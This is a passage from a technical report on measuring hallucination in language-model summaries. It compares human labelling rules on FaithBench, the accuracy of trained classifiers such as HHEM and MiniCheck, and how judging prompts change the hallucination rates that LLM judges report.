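| Consistent, benign, unwanted | 0.679 |
| Consistent or benign, questionable, unwanted | 0.582 |

Even the experts, then, were much better at separating good summaries from bad ones than at classifying the cases in between. The figures presumably reflect agreement after the annotators had discussed their differences, since first-round agreement was much lower. Bao and colleagues encouraged confident annotators to keep their judgments during that discussion, so some of the remaining disagreement was deliberate rather than careless.

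### One set of summaries, three hallucination rates

Tamber and colleagues gave each of the 750 summaries the most severe label that a majority of its annotators supported. They labeled 396 summaries unwanted, 67 questionable, 84 benign and 203 consistent. The hallucination rate here is the share of summaries whose label counts as a hallucination, so it depends on which labels are included.

| Labels counted as hallucinations | Summaries | Hallucination rate |
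|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 396 of 750 | 52.8% |
| Unwanted and questionable | 463 of 750 | 61.7% |
| Unwanted, questionable and benign | 547 of 750 | 72.9% |

The rate changes by 20 percentage points even though the summaries and the human verdicts stay the same. The gap would be smaller on ordinary articles, where fewer summaries are borderline, but the rates there are also much lower.

The method of combining annotators' labels also matters. Bao and colleagues had used the worst label any annotator gave, so one person's objection was enough to decide the label. Averaged over the ten models, their rates are 56.5%, 66.8% and 76.7%, four or five points higher in each row.

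The choice of labels raises some models' rates more than others, so it can change their order on a leaderboard. Below are six of the ten models, with the rates that Bao and colleagues published and each model's rank among the ten in brackets.

| Model | Unwanted | Plus questionable | Plus benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0% (1) | 53.3% (1) | 66.7% (2) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.0% (2) | 53.3% (1) | 61.3% (1) |
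| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.0% (3) | 54.7% (3) | 68.0% (3) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.0% (3) | 61.3% (4) | 82.7% (7) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.3% (5) | 66.7% (6) | 77.3% (5) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56.0% (6) | 64.0% (5) | 69.3% (4) |

GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo change places, but each model wrote only 75 summaries, and these two never differ by more than four. The reversal between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash is larger. Claude had 36 summaries with unwanted content and Gemini had 42, but when all three labels are counted, Claude had 62 and Gemini had 52. The main reason is that the worst content anyone found was benign in 16 of Claude's summaries, compared with 4 of Gemini's. Claude apparently added more true or reasonable material, and whether that counts as a fault depends on the rule.

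Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Command-R take the last three places under every counting rule, though their order varies.

A judge's measured accuracy depends on the same choice. The 84.0% balanced accuracy in the first section, which o3-mini reached with a method called FaithJudge, leaves out the 151 questionable and benign summaries. The judge flagged 38 of the 67 questionable summaries and 34 of the 84 benign ones. With those verdicts included, the counts from Tamber and colleagues give these results.

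| Treatment of the borderline labels | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both left out | 81.3% | 86.7% | 84.0% |
| Both count as unsupported | 72.0% | 86.7% | 79.4% |
| Only questionable counts as unsupported | 77.8% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Both count as supported | 81.3% | 72.0% | 76.7% |

Tamber and colleagues report 77.6% with both labels counted as unsupported. Their figure differs from the 79.4% here because it comes from a separate test on the slightly smaller set of FaithBench articles in their own leaderboard. In both tests, the judge scores several points higher when the borderline cases are excluded. No way of classifying those cases brings the score back to 84%, because the judge's verdicts on them follow neither the strict rule nor the lenient one.

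### When people reconsider the labels

FaithBench records where its annotators were unsure, but many older datasets have only two labels, so a borderline summary gets one or the other. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when people review such labels alongside a model's objections.

The study used two sets of news summaries that humans had already labelled, 235 from QAGS-C and 1,600 from SummEval. The labels follow different standards. SummEval counts a summary as consistent only if all three experts rated it five out of five for consistency, while QAGS-C requires agreement from only two of three experts on each sentence. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged every summary. The prompt defined hallucination in one short sentence, as information the article does not support, and asked for a reason and the exact words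 at fault.

The two models and the human label all agreed on about 83% of the summaries in QAGS-C and 85% of those in SummEval. Two of the researchers re-examined all 41 disputed summaries in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval. They could see the original label and both models' reasons, and each applied their own idea of what a hallucination is. Working separately, they agreed on 88% of the re-examined QAGS-C summaries and 83% of the SummEval ones, and then discussed the summaries they disagreed on.

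When both models contradicted the original label, the final verdict agreed with them in 15 of 21 cases in QAGS-C and 55 of 63 in SummEval. Their judgments were most convincing when they found an error the annotators had missed.

| Both models disagreed with the human label | QAGS-C: models upheld | SummEval: models upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Models flagged a summary that people had passed | 9 of 10 | 34 of 34 |
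| Models passed a summary that people had flagged | 6 of 11 | 21 of 29 |

The hallucination rate, measured as the share of summaries, rose from 51.9% to 56.2% in QAGS-C and from 18.4% to 20.5% in SummEval. The 20.5% figure seems to include only the 100 summaries that the adjudicators reviewed. If results for the other 142 changed in the same proportion, the rate would be about 23.5%. Gemini's measured accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 87.7% to 96.2%, although its verdicts did not change.

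This is good evidence that the old labels contain missed errors, because a reason that quotes the offending words is easy to check. It is weaker evidence that the models are as accurate as the new figures suggest. The adjudicators were among the study's authors, had no background in hallucination research, and had read the models' arguments but no comparable defence of the original label. If they still disagreed after discussion, the label was decided by majority vote, with one vote each for the original label, the two models and the two adjudicators. If both models had opposed the original label, it was therefore overturned by three votes to two. Nobody re-examined the summaries where both models agreed with the original label, so any error the models shared with the annotators stayed in the data.

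The two models also applied the same one-sentence definition differently. Gemini alone flagged 31 of the 141 disputed summaries, and GPT-5 Mini alone flagged 3. Atasoy and colleagues suspect that Gemini counts more kinds of content as hallucination, and they recommend a more detailed definition in the prompt.

### A judge that blamed the messenger

An imprecise definition can also produce a false finding. Rodrigues (2026) documents a case from his own research in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*. He studied teams of three AI agents, which were language models given the roles of planner, booking agent and adviser. The agents prepared a holiday together and, in some conditions, read one another's messages. The booking agent's instructions gave it the wrong destination and told it to keep reporting that destination in its updates.

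The judge, GPT-4o mini, received one agent's output and six true facts about the trip, such as the destination, dates and budget. It had to flag every fact that was incompatible with any statement in the output. The hallucination rate here is the share of facts flagged, which was 28.9% when the agents exchanged no messages and 55.4% when each saw everything the others wrote. An earlier version of the paper, based on earlier runs, reported a similar rise and called it contamination, meaning that one agent's error had spread to the other agents.

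If the planner writes that the booking record lists Lisbon while the task says Barcelona, it is correctly reporting an error. The judge would still flag the sentence, because Lisbon conflicts with the true destination. Agents write more sentences like this as they see more messages.

The agents' outputs from the first runs had not been saved, so Rodrigues re-scored outputs from a later, unpublished round, which produced the 28.9% and 55.4% figures. For each fact, three judge models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba decided by majority vote whether the output asserted a wrong value as its own, attributed a wrong value to somebody else, gave the correct value or didn't mention the fact. All figures except those in the last column are percentages of facts.

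| Measure | No messages | All messages shared | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 28.9 | 55.4 | +26.5 |
| New judges: wrong value attributed to another source | 14.8 | 36.9 | +22.0 |
| New judges: wrong value asserted | 12.5 | 10.4 | −2.1 |

Almost all of the rise comes from outputs that report the wrong destination without asserting it. The planner and the adviser wrote 50 of the re-scored outputs in the shared-message condition. The judges' majority verdict was that 49 of these attributed the wrong destination to another source, one gave only the correct destination, and none adopted the wrong one. The change in asserted errors has a 95% confidence interval of −4.6 to +0.4 points, which is compatible with no effect. Rodrigues withdrew the contamination claim.

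The new result is also limited, because it rests on ten trials with shared messages and no person has yet checked the judges' labels. When Rodrigues ran 40 new trials in each condition with Claude models as judges, asserted errors fell by 5.1 points if both judges had to agree on an error and rose by 1.6 points if one judge was enough. In trials that used a Llama model for the agents, 2 of 40 teammate outputs adopted the wrong destination. Some errors may therefore spread, but none of these results comes close to an increase of 26.5 points.

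The agents' prompts also asked them to point out discrepancies, which must have encouraged such reports. But when Rodrigues removed those requests, sharing messages still led to more such reports. A score of this kind would rank a team that hides its disagreements above one that discusses them openly.

Leaderboard judges have a source document, not just a list of facts, which should help. But news articles often report disputed claims. If an article reports a minister's false statement about unemployment, a faithful summary has to include the statement and attribute it to the minister. A judge needs to check for that attribution, but neither the strict FACTS prompt nor the one-sentence definition in Atasoy and colleagues' study mentions it.

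### Strict and lenient rules

The main argument for a strict rule is that different people can apply it and get the same result, because they only have to check the same document. A lenient rule also requires them to decide whether an addition is true, well known or welcome. A judge model has to decide this from memory, so the test of faithfulness becomes partly a test of factuality, and the model may have the facts wrong.

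Some evidence suggests that judges do this badly. Tamber and colleagues also asked o3-mini to sort the FaithBench summaries into consistent, benign and unwanted. Of the 84 benign summaries, it labeled 10 correctly, 51 as consistent and 23 as unwanted. They decided to use the method only for two-way verdicts.

Strictness makes verdicts more repeatable when a detail is simply absent from the source, as "Joe" is. It doesn't settle disputes over "almost 3 hours" or "the August of last year", because even a strict judge has to decide what the source means. In FaithBench, the questionable label reduced agreement more than the benign label did.

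The argument for leniency is that a hallucination rate should reflect something readers care about. Bao and colleagues point out that users often value what a model adds through reasoning and knowledge. Under the strictest count, a summary that supplies a president's first name fails, just like one that invents a quotation. But "benign" also covers some odd cases. In one FaithBench example, the source reads "I ate a lot for lunch" and the response says that overeating causes obesity. The claim is true, but few readers would want it in a summary.

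The strict count is probably the better guide for contracts and medical records, where even a correct addition could mislead. For a news digest, counting only unwanted content is more relevant. A leaderboard could serve both uses by publishing the labels separately, as FaithBench does. But it would need a judge that can tell benign additions from unwanted ones, and o3-mini could not do so reliably even when given nine labelled summaries of the same article.

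## Trained classifiers as judges

HHEM gives a whole summary a single score, so it can't separate benign additions from unwanted ones. Small classifiers like it take little compute to run and always give the same score for the same input. But they miss many hallucinations in published tests, though most of those tests used an open version of HHEM, not the commercial version Vectara now uses for its leaderboard.

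### From two texts to a verdict

HHEM-2.1-Open is the easiest version to examine because anyone can download it. According to Vectara, it works as follows:

1. A program inserts the source document and the summary into a fixed template, which asks whether the hypothesis (the summary) is true given the premise (the source).
2. The model reads both texts together and produces two values, one for "hallucinated" and one for "consistent".
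3. The program converts these into two scores that add up to 1, and keeps the one for "consistent".
4. If that score is below the cut-off, usually 0.5, the summary counts as hallucinated.

Editing the template would not make the model apply a new rule, even though the template looks like a prompt. The model also outputs its verdicts without explanations.

Vectara publishes scores for a few short test pairs. Six of them are below, two of them abridged.

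| Source | Response | Supported? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rider jumps over a broken-down airplane. | The rider is outdoors. | Yes | 0.897 |
| I am in California. | I am in United States. | Yes | 0.647 |
| A boy jumps on a skateboard mid-bridge. | The boy skates down the sidewalk. | No | 0.185 |
| I am in United States. | I am in California. | No | 0.129 |
| Mark Wahlberg was a fan of Manny. | Manny was a fan of Mark Wahlberg. | No | 0.054 |
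| The capital of France is Berlin. | The capital of France is Paris. | No | 0.011 |

Moving the cut-off changes the verdicts, and the hallucination rate (here the share of responses flagged) changes with them.

| Cut-off | Unsupported responses flagged | Supported responses flagged | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 67% |
| 0.7 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 83% |

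A cut-off of 0.5 works perfectly here because the examples are easy. On harder material, the scores of supported and unsupported responses overlap, so a higher cut-off catches more hallucinations but also wrongly flags more supported responses. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection*, which compares the open and commercial models, shows a severe overlap on summaries from RAGTruth, a dataset of language models' responses with human labels. The open model's median score for hallucinated summaries was at least 0.643, whatever the length of the source, so at least half of them passed the 0.5 cut-off. Raising the cut-off to 0.65 would catch little more than half at best, and it would wrongly flag the sentence about being in the United States.

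A score of 0.647 is closer to a degree of confidence that the source supports the summary than to the share of the summary that it supports. Reading the score as confidence requires a well-calibrated classifier, meaning that about 80% of the summaries that score 0.8 are supported. Vectara's *HHEM v2* lists calibration among the improvements in the second generation.

### HHEM's versions

HHEM stands for Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, after the late Simon Mark Hughes, who led the development of the original.

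| Version | Released | Input limit | Languages | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-1.0 | 2023 | 512 tokens | English | Open |
| HHEM-2.0 | April 2024 | None stated | 3 | Vectara's platform |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 2024 | None stated | English | Open |
| HHEM-2.3 | By late 2025 | None stated | 11 | Vectara's platform |

Vectara built HHEM-1.0 on DeBERTa, a small Microsoft language model. It trained the model first on textual entailment data and then on three other datasets: FEVER, which pairs claims with evidence from Wikipedia; VitaminC, which uses Wikipedia passages from before and after an edit; and PAWS, which pairs sentences that have nearly the same words but often different meanings. None of these contains summaries by modern language models.

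HHEM-1.0 had a limit of 512 tokens, about 380 English words, for the source and summary together. A quarter of the texts in the first version of the leaderboard had about 424 words or more, so the model could not have processed them in full. Any detail a summary took from the unprocessed part would have looked unsupported.

HHEM-1.0 could also be wrong about short texts. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* gives the example of a passage about the film *Boyhood* that doesn't say who made it, and a summary that names a director and two writers. HHEM-1.0 scored the summary 0.979, indicating that it was almost certainly consistent with the passage, while HHEM-2.1 scored it 0.258. Vectara's results for RAGTruth summaries suggest that this was typical. The specificity in the table below can be calculated from the other two columns.

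| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-1.0 | 9.3% | 97.4% | 53.4% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 31.9% | 97.0% | 64.4% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version), prompted | 27.0% | 98.3% | 62.6% |

All three judges rarely flagged a supported summary, but they missed most of the unsupported ones. HHEM-1.0, the judge behind Vectara's first table, caught fewer than one in ten unsupported summaries, compared with 70.8% of those from older systems in the AggreFact dataset.

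Vectara keeps the training of later versions of HHEM confidential. Tamber and colleagues disclose only that the training data for HHEM-2.1-Open included RAGTruth's training set. The model's low sensitivity on RAGTruth is especially striking because it had been trained on similar examples.

### The open model and the commercial one

HHEM-2.1-Open accepts texts of any length but may not handle long ones well. It builds on T5, a Google model that was trained mostly on short inputs. Vectara says that HHEM-2.3 uses a more advanced base model with a much longer context window. At every source length, HHEM-2.3 detected at least 75.8% of the hallucinated RAGTruth summaries, while HHEM-2.1-Open detected at most 37.7%.

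The gap is smaller on TofuEval, a set of interview and meeting summaries. The errors in these summaries are often subtler, such as presenting an opinion as a fact. These are Vectara's balanced accuracies for sources shorter and longer than 4,608 characters (roughly 1,000 tokens).

| Sources | HHEM-2.1-Open | HHEM-2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews, shorter | 71.6% | 78.5% |
| Interviews, longer | 62.6% | 78.2% |
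| Meetings, shorter | 63.4% | 77.9% |
| Meetings, longer | 78.6% | 86.0% |

The open model did worse on longer interviews, but both models did better on longer meetings, so length alone doesn't determine how hard a text is to judge. HHEM-2.3 still missed 41% of the hallucinated responses about shorter meetings and 27% of those about longer ones.

Vectara ran this test on its own product, and it doesn't disclose what data it used to train HHEM-2.3 or whether the comparison used only RAGTruth's test set. If HHEM-2.3 was trained on some of the examples in the comparison, its lead on RAGTruth would partly reflect memorization. The test is also a poor guide to accuracy on the current leaderboard, where articles can be as long as 32,000 tokens.

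### Four datasets compared

Tamber and colleagues made the broadest comparison of HHEM with its rivals, testing the open versions on four datasets. Their AggreFact subset contains summaries from systems that predate ChatGPT, while the RAGTruth summaries come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral models. They used only the meetings from TofuEval, and they excluded the borderline cases from FaithBench, the set of difficult summaries described in the previous section.

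The table gives balanced accuracy, in percent, for verdicts on whole summaries. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size.

| Judge | Parameters | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-1.0-Open | 184 million | 78.9 | 53.4 | 56.5 | 50.5 | 59.8 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 110 million | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 | 65.8 |
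| TrueTeacher | 11 billion | 77.6 | 61.6 | 57.4 | 53.3 | 62.5 |
| MiniCheck, small | 355 million | 74.2 | 66.3 | 54.4 | 55.0 | 62.5 |
| MiniCheck, large | 7 billion | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 | 73.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, prompted | 7 billion | 72.8 | 67.6 | 69.0 | 53.4 | 65.7 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | Undisclosed | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 | 77.4 |

The judges' scores are within 8 points of one another on AggreFact but spread over more than 30 points on RAGTruth. A classifier that detects errors made by older summarizers may therefore be nearly useless on the output of newer ones, as HHEM-1.0 was.

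HHEM-2.1-Open does well for its size, matching a prompted Qwen model about sixty times larger and beating TrueTeacher, a Google classifier a hundred times larger. But the large MiniCheck is clearly better. MiniCheck's developers had little human-labelled data, so they used a strong language model to write training examples, including unsupported claims. GPT-4 wrote the examples for the original MiniCheck. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Llama model with 405 billion parameters produced 35,000 examples for the large version. AlignScore, another classifier in the comparison, trained on 4.7 million examples, but its larger version averaged only 58.3%, so the quantity of training data is evidently not the most important factor.

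### Why FaithBench is unfair to some judges

Bao and colleagues chose FaithBench's articles by looking for disagreement among automatic judges, including HHEM-2.1-Open. This lowers those judges' scores. Suppose two judges are each right about 80% of summaries and make their mistakes independently. They will disagree about 32% of the summaries, and exactly one of them will be right each time. If a researcher keeps only the disputed summaries, each judge's accuracy falls to 50%. A third judge of the same quality, whose errors are independent of theirs, would still score 80%.

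The real selection was milder, because FaithBench also includes some summaries on which the judges agreed. Tamber and colleagues still warn that HHEM, TrueTeacher and GPT-4o with the prompt Bao and colleagues used for selection may do worse on FaithBench than they otherwise would. GPT-4o's results fit this warning. It scored 62.5% on FaithBench with the selection prompt and 65.9% with a prompt from FACTS Grounding, but on the other three datasets it scored about 2 points higher on average with the selection prompt.

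FaithBench is also hard. The large MiniCheck wasn't used in the selection and still scored only 55.7%. Without FaithBench, the averages rise to 70.1% for HHEM-2.1-Open, 79.4% for the large MiniCheck and 82.4% for GPT-4o. HHEM's deficit widens slightly, so the unfair selection doesn't explain why it trails the other two.

Tamber and colleagues also compared how ten models ranked on Vectara's leaderboard, which used HHEM-2.1-Open as its judge at the time, with how they ranked under FaithBench's human labels. The two rankings disagreed on 16 of the 45 possible pairs of models, while a random order would disagree on 22.5 on average. HHEM's errors don't explain all of the disagreement, since the leaderboard used about 1,000 articles, most of them easier than FaithBench's 75.

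### Checking claim by claim

Instead of scoring a whole summary at once, an evaluator can split it into claims, as FActScore does, and check each one against the source. For example, "The Forth Bridge opened in 1890 and is made of steel" contains two claims, and the Forth Bridge text supports only the one about the date. A classifier might give the whole sentence a middling score, but it should give the claim about steel a low score when that claim is checked separately.

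Splitting a summary into claims makes small errors harder to overlook. But since one flagged claim fails the whole summary, each additional claim raises the chance of a false alarm. If a classifier wrongly flags 3% of supported claims, independently of one another, it will fail 26% of faithful summaries with ten claims. Splitting can also introduce errors, for example if a claim loses the context that made it true.

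Tamber and colleagues tested both methods, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to extract the claims. Checking each claim separately raised HHEM-2.1-Open's average from 65.8% to 67.1% and the small MiniCheck's from 62.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the large MiniCheck's from 73.5% to 71.2%. Four of the seven classifiers they tested improved and three got worse.

HHEM's improvement is doubtful too. It comes from FaithBench, where the score rose from 52.6% to 66.7%, while the average on the other three datasets fell from 70.1% to 67.3%. Bao and colleagues selected FaithBench's articles partly by HHEM's verdicts on whole summaries, which probably lowers HHEM's score less when it checks each claim separately.

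Si and colleagues found that using GPT-4.1 to break MiniCheck's inputs into smaller facts had almost no effect, moving its score from 80.7 to 80.8. However, their test already presented individual claims, so there was less to split.

### Unfamiliar text, long sources and bad labels

A classifier's accuracy depends heavily on its training data. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Critic, a classifier trained on dialogue. On three sets of dialogues from the Begin benchmark, Critic scored between 0.74 and 0.83 on weighted F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1. On two sets from the HaluEval benchmark, it scored 0.49 and 0.53, no better than guessing. GPT-4 was steadier, scoring from 0.66 to 0.84 across the five sets.

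On two of the Begin sets, two other automatic measures labelled every response a hallucination. Most responses in those sets were hallucinations, so the measures agreed with the better judges much of the time and seemed accurate. This finding shows why the paper's subtitle calls hallucination detection a "mirage". Kulkarni and colleagues did not test HHEM, and they studied dialogue and question answering, so their figures don't transfer directly to summaries.

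HaluEval, on which Critic did poorly, was easy for a classifier trained on it. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on several datasets in turn. It reached an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval's questions but only 0.671 on RAGTruth's. (F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged responses that are unsupported.) HaluEval's hallucinations came from a model instructed to produce wrong answers, which seem to have a recognizable style. RAGTruth's errors arose naturally and look more like the correct answers around them.

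Chen and colleagues also released their own dataset, TRIVIA+, with naturally occurring errors and sources of up to 94,000 characters. They compared the Mistral classifier with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had only a carefully written prompt and no examples. Claude did slightly better overall, with an F1 of 0.694 against 0.663, and the difference came from the long sources.

| Length of source (characters) | Trained Mistral 7B | Prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
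|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 0.725 | 0.712 |
| 1,000 to 5,000 | 0.702 | 0.722 |
| Over 5,000 | 0.504 | 0.621 |

Five thousand characters is about 800 words, and many business documents are longer. Chen and colleagues' result is a reason to want published error rates for HHEM-2.3 on long articles, although they didn't test HHEM or MiniCheck.

Incorrect training labels lowered the Mistral classifier's F1 from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643, depending on how the researchers had introduced the errors. Incorrect test labels distorted the measurement more, so a judge's high score means little if another model supplied the labels. When Chen and colleagues gave Claude a few worked examples, its F1 was 0.929 against labels from a language model but 0.692 against human labels.

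The best result so far for a small judge comes from FaithLens, an 8-billion-parameter model that explains each verdict. Si and colleagues had a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write explanations for existing training examples. They discarded an example if DeepSeek's verdict was wrong or if the explanation didn't make the untrained model more confident of the right verdict. They then used reinforcement learning, giving FaithLens one reward for a correct verdict and another if its explanation led a weaker model to the same correct verdict.

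Across 12 datasets, FaithLens averaged 86.4 out of 100 on macro-F1, the mean of the F1 scores for the two verdicts. It effectively tied with GPT-5.2, which scored 86.1, and beat MiniCheck, which scored 80.7. Stronger language models have appeared since. GPT-4o scored only 76.1, behind MiniCheck, although it had been ahead in Tamber and colleagues' comparison. The two comparisons used different prompts and metrics, and 11 of the 12 datasets belong to a collection that MiniCheck's developers assembled. Si and colleagues used a cleaned version of the data because earlier researchers had found 9.1% of the original examples ambiguous and 6.6% mislabelled. Errors on that scale could easily reverse the order of judges that are a few points apart.

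### Cost and repeatability

HHEM-2.1-Open needs less than 600 megabytes of memory and takes about 1.5 seconds to judge a 2,000-token input on an ordinary desktop processor. Si and colleagues put the cost of judging 1,200 examples at $0.10 for FaithLens and $15.30 for GPT-5.2. At those prices, judging one model's summaries of all 7,731 articles on Vectara's leaderboard would cost about $0.64 with FaithLens or $99 with GPT-5.2. The actual cost would be higher because many of the articles are long, but even several hundred dollars per model is affordable for a leaderboard. Cost and speed matter more to a company that wants to check every answer before a customer sees it.

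The stronger argument for using a classifier on a leaderboard is that it stays the same until somebody replaces it. Vectara used a published prompt to test GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges on RAGTruth, and found that their precision and sensitivity were nearly the reverse of what the RAGTruth paper reported. Vectara suspected that OpenAI had updated the models in between, but didn't test this. If a judge changes without notice, a model's reported hallucination rate can change even though its summaries haven't.

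HHEM-2.3 runs only on Vectara's platform, so outsiders can't keep a copy and repeat the scoring after Vectara moves to a newer version. They can keep and rerun HHEM-2.1-Open, but it missed about two thirds of the unsupported summaries in RAGTruth.

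## Language models prompted to judge

A prompted judge follows written instructions, so an organizer can change its standard by editing the prompt instead of training a new model. But its verdicts depend heavily on the prompt. When Google tried seven judging prompts for FACTS Grounding in 2024, GPT-4o flagged 1.5% of a set of responses with one prompt and 46% of the same responses with another. Judges become more accurate if the prompt includes other annotated responses to the same source, but people have to annotate those responses first.

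### What the judge receives and returns

A judging prompt is usually a template, a fixed text with gaps. In most of the templates that Jacovi and colleagues published, a program fills the gaps with the user's request, the source document and the response. The templates differ mainly in what the judge must return.

The simplest prompt calls for a single verdict on the whole response. The judge reasons step by step and then answers "Accurate", or "Inaccurate" if the response contradicts the document or can't be verified from it.

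Researchers still use this format. In *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026), the judge answers "True" if a response is hallucinated and "False" if it is supported. The prompt's definition of hallucination covers information that is "incorrect, fabricated, or not supported by the evidence", which mixes factuality with faithfulness. It also lists misreading the question as an example, although an answer that does this can still be faithful to the source.

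Another FACTS template opens with the same instructions as the single-verdict one, but the judge must list and label each sentence of the response before giving a final answer. A further template gives the judge one span of the response at a time and requires it to point to the evidence for each verdict, so a long response needs many separate calls to the judge.

The strict four-label prompt described earlier has the judge return a small record in JSON, a format that programs can read, for every sentence. For a two-sentence response about the Forth Bridge, the records might look like this.

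| Sentence | Label | Reason | Excerpt from the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Forth Bridge opened in 1890. | Supported | The source gives the date. | "It opened in March 1890." |
| The bridge is made of steel. | Unsupported | The source doesn't mention the material. | None |

The second sentence is enough to fail the response. A person can check the excerpts without reading the whole document. In the looser version, which omits the paragraph about strictness, the judge must also quote the nearest passage it can find for an unsupported sentence.

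The last template adds a second check. After filling in the records, the judge sees each sentence again with only the excerpt it quoted, and answers yes or no to whether the excerpt entails the sentence. This should catch verdicts supported by irrelevant quotations, but the judge no longer sees the excerpt's context. In the example above, the excerpt says only that "it" opened in March 1890, so a judge that reads literally could answer no because "it" might be a different bridge.

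### Seven templates, one set of responses

Jacovi and colleagues tested these six templates and a seventh, which they did not print. They named it after SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of short closed-book questions. A template made for SimpleQA would compare a short answer with a known correct one, which is a very different task from checking every claim in a long response.

The paper compares the judges' verdicts with human labels on a private set of responses. It reports 402 responses, with a ratio of supported to unsupported of 87 to 13. However, its published percentages fit 406 responses, of which people had labeled 344 supported and 62 (15.3%) unsupported. The GPT-4o counts below are calculated from these inferred totals.

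| Template | Unsupported responses missed (of 62) | Supported responses wrongly failed (of 344) | Share of all responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 61 (98.4%) | 5 (1.5%) | 1.5% |
| Single verdict | 58 (93.5%) | 4 (1.2%) | 2.0% |
| Sentence labels, then verdict | 54 (87.1%) | 11 (3.2%) | 4.7% |
| One span at a time | 40 (64.5%) | 35 (10.2%) | 14.0% |
| Sentence records, looser | 33 (53.2%) | 40 (11.6%) | 17.0% |
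| Sentence records, strict | 20 (32.3%) | 59 (17.2%) | 24.9% |
| Strict, with second check | 11 (17.7%) | 135 (39.2%) | 45.8% |

With the SimpleQA template, GPT-4o flagged six responses, only one of which was unsupported. With the second check, it flagged 186, of which 51 were unsupported. A leaderboard built on the SimpleQA template would show almost no hallucinations, while one built on the second check would show about three times as many as people found.

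The second check did more harm than good here. GPT-4o flagged 9 more unsupported responses than it did with the strict prompt alone, but it also wrongly flagged 76 more supported ones. This may be because the excerpts lacked context, though the paper doesn't investigate it.

A model can also judge poorly even when it flags about as many responses as people do. When given one span at a time, GPT-4o flagged 57 responses and people flagged 62, but only 22 responses were in both groups.

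The other two judges responded to the templates in broadly the same way. These are the shares of responses that each one flagged.

| Template | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 1.5% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Single verdict | 2.0% | 4.2% | 9.9% |
| Sentence labels, then verdict | 4.7% | 3.2% | 18.0% |
| One span at a time | 14.0% | 11.8% | 31.0% |
| Sentence records, looser | 17.0% | 8.1% | 34.2% |
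| Sentence records, strict | 24.9% | 11.1% | 40.1% |
| Strict, with second check | 45.8% | 27.6% | 52.7% |

Judges seem to catch more unsupported responses when they have to label each sentence before giving a verdict. The number caught rose from 4 to 8 for GPT-4o, from 3 to 8 for Gemini and from 17 to 34 for Claude.

But judge models don't all apply the same standard when given the same prompt. With the strict prompt, Claude flagged almost four times as many responses as Gemini. This helps explain why Gemini and GPT-4o disagreed so much about o1-preview on the leaderboard, even though both used that prompt.

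For each judge, Jacovi and colleagues chose the template with the highest macro-F1. Plain accuracy would have been a poor criterion, because GPT-4o's most accurate template, the single verdict, scored 84.7%, exactly what a judge would score by passing every response. Balanced accuracy would have been a reasonable alternative, and would have changed the template for two of the three judges. Claude would have judged one span at a time (78.3% balanced accuracy, against 71.8% for its chosen template), and Gemini would have used the second check (70.8% against 69.2%). On this set, Claude would then have missed 13 unsupported responses instead of 28, but wrongly failed 77 supported ones instead of 39.

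The miss rates are based on only 62 unsupported responses, so they have margins of error of up to about 12 percentage points. The researchers also chose the winning templates using the same responses they used to report the error rates, so the winners' reported error rates are probably a little too low. The leaderboard has since moved to newer judges, which Google tested separately.

### Different prompts suit different judges

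Tamber and colleagues give more evidence that how well a prompt works depends on the model it is given to. They tested six judges with three prompts: the strict FACTS prompt, the yes-or-no prompt from Luo and colleagues, and one from the RAGAS toolkit, in which the judge verifies a list of claims extracted from the summary. The figures are balanced accuracy, in percent, averaged over the four datasets used in the previous section.

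| Judge | Strict FACTS prompt | Yes or no | List of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6 | 58.2 | 67.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.9 | 65.7 | 65.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 67.4 | 75.3 | 70.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.4 | 73.2 | 72.3 |
| GPT-4o | 76.6 | 77.4 | 73.0 |
| o3-mini | 75.0 | 76.2 | 72.1 |

A ready-made list of claims helped the smallest Llama a great deal but made GPT-4o worse. On the meeting summaries in TofuEval, changing the prompt changed which judge was better. The larger Qwen model trailed GPT-4o by 7.5 points with the FACTS prompt and led it by 1.8 with the yes-or-no prompt.

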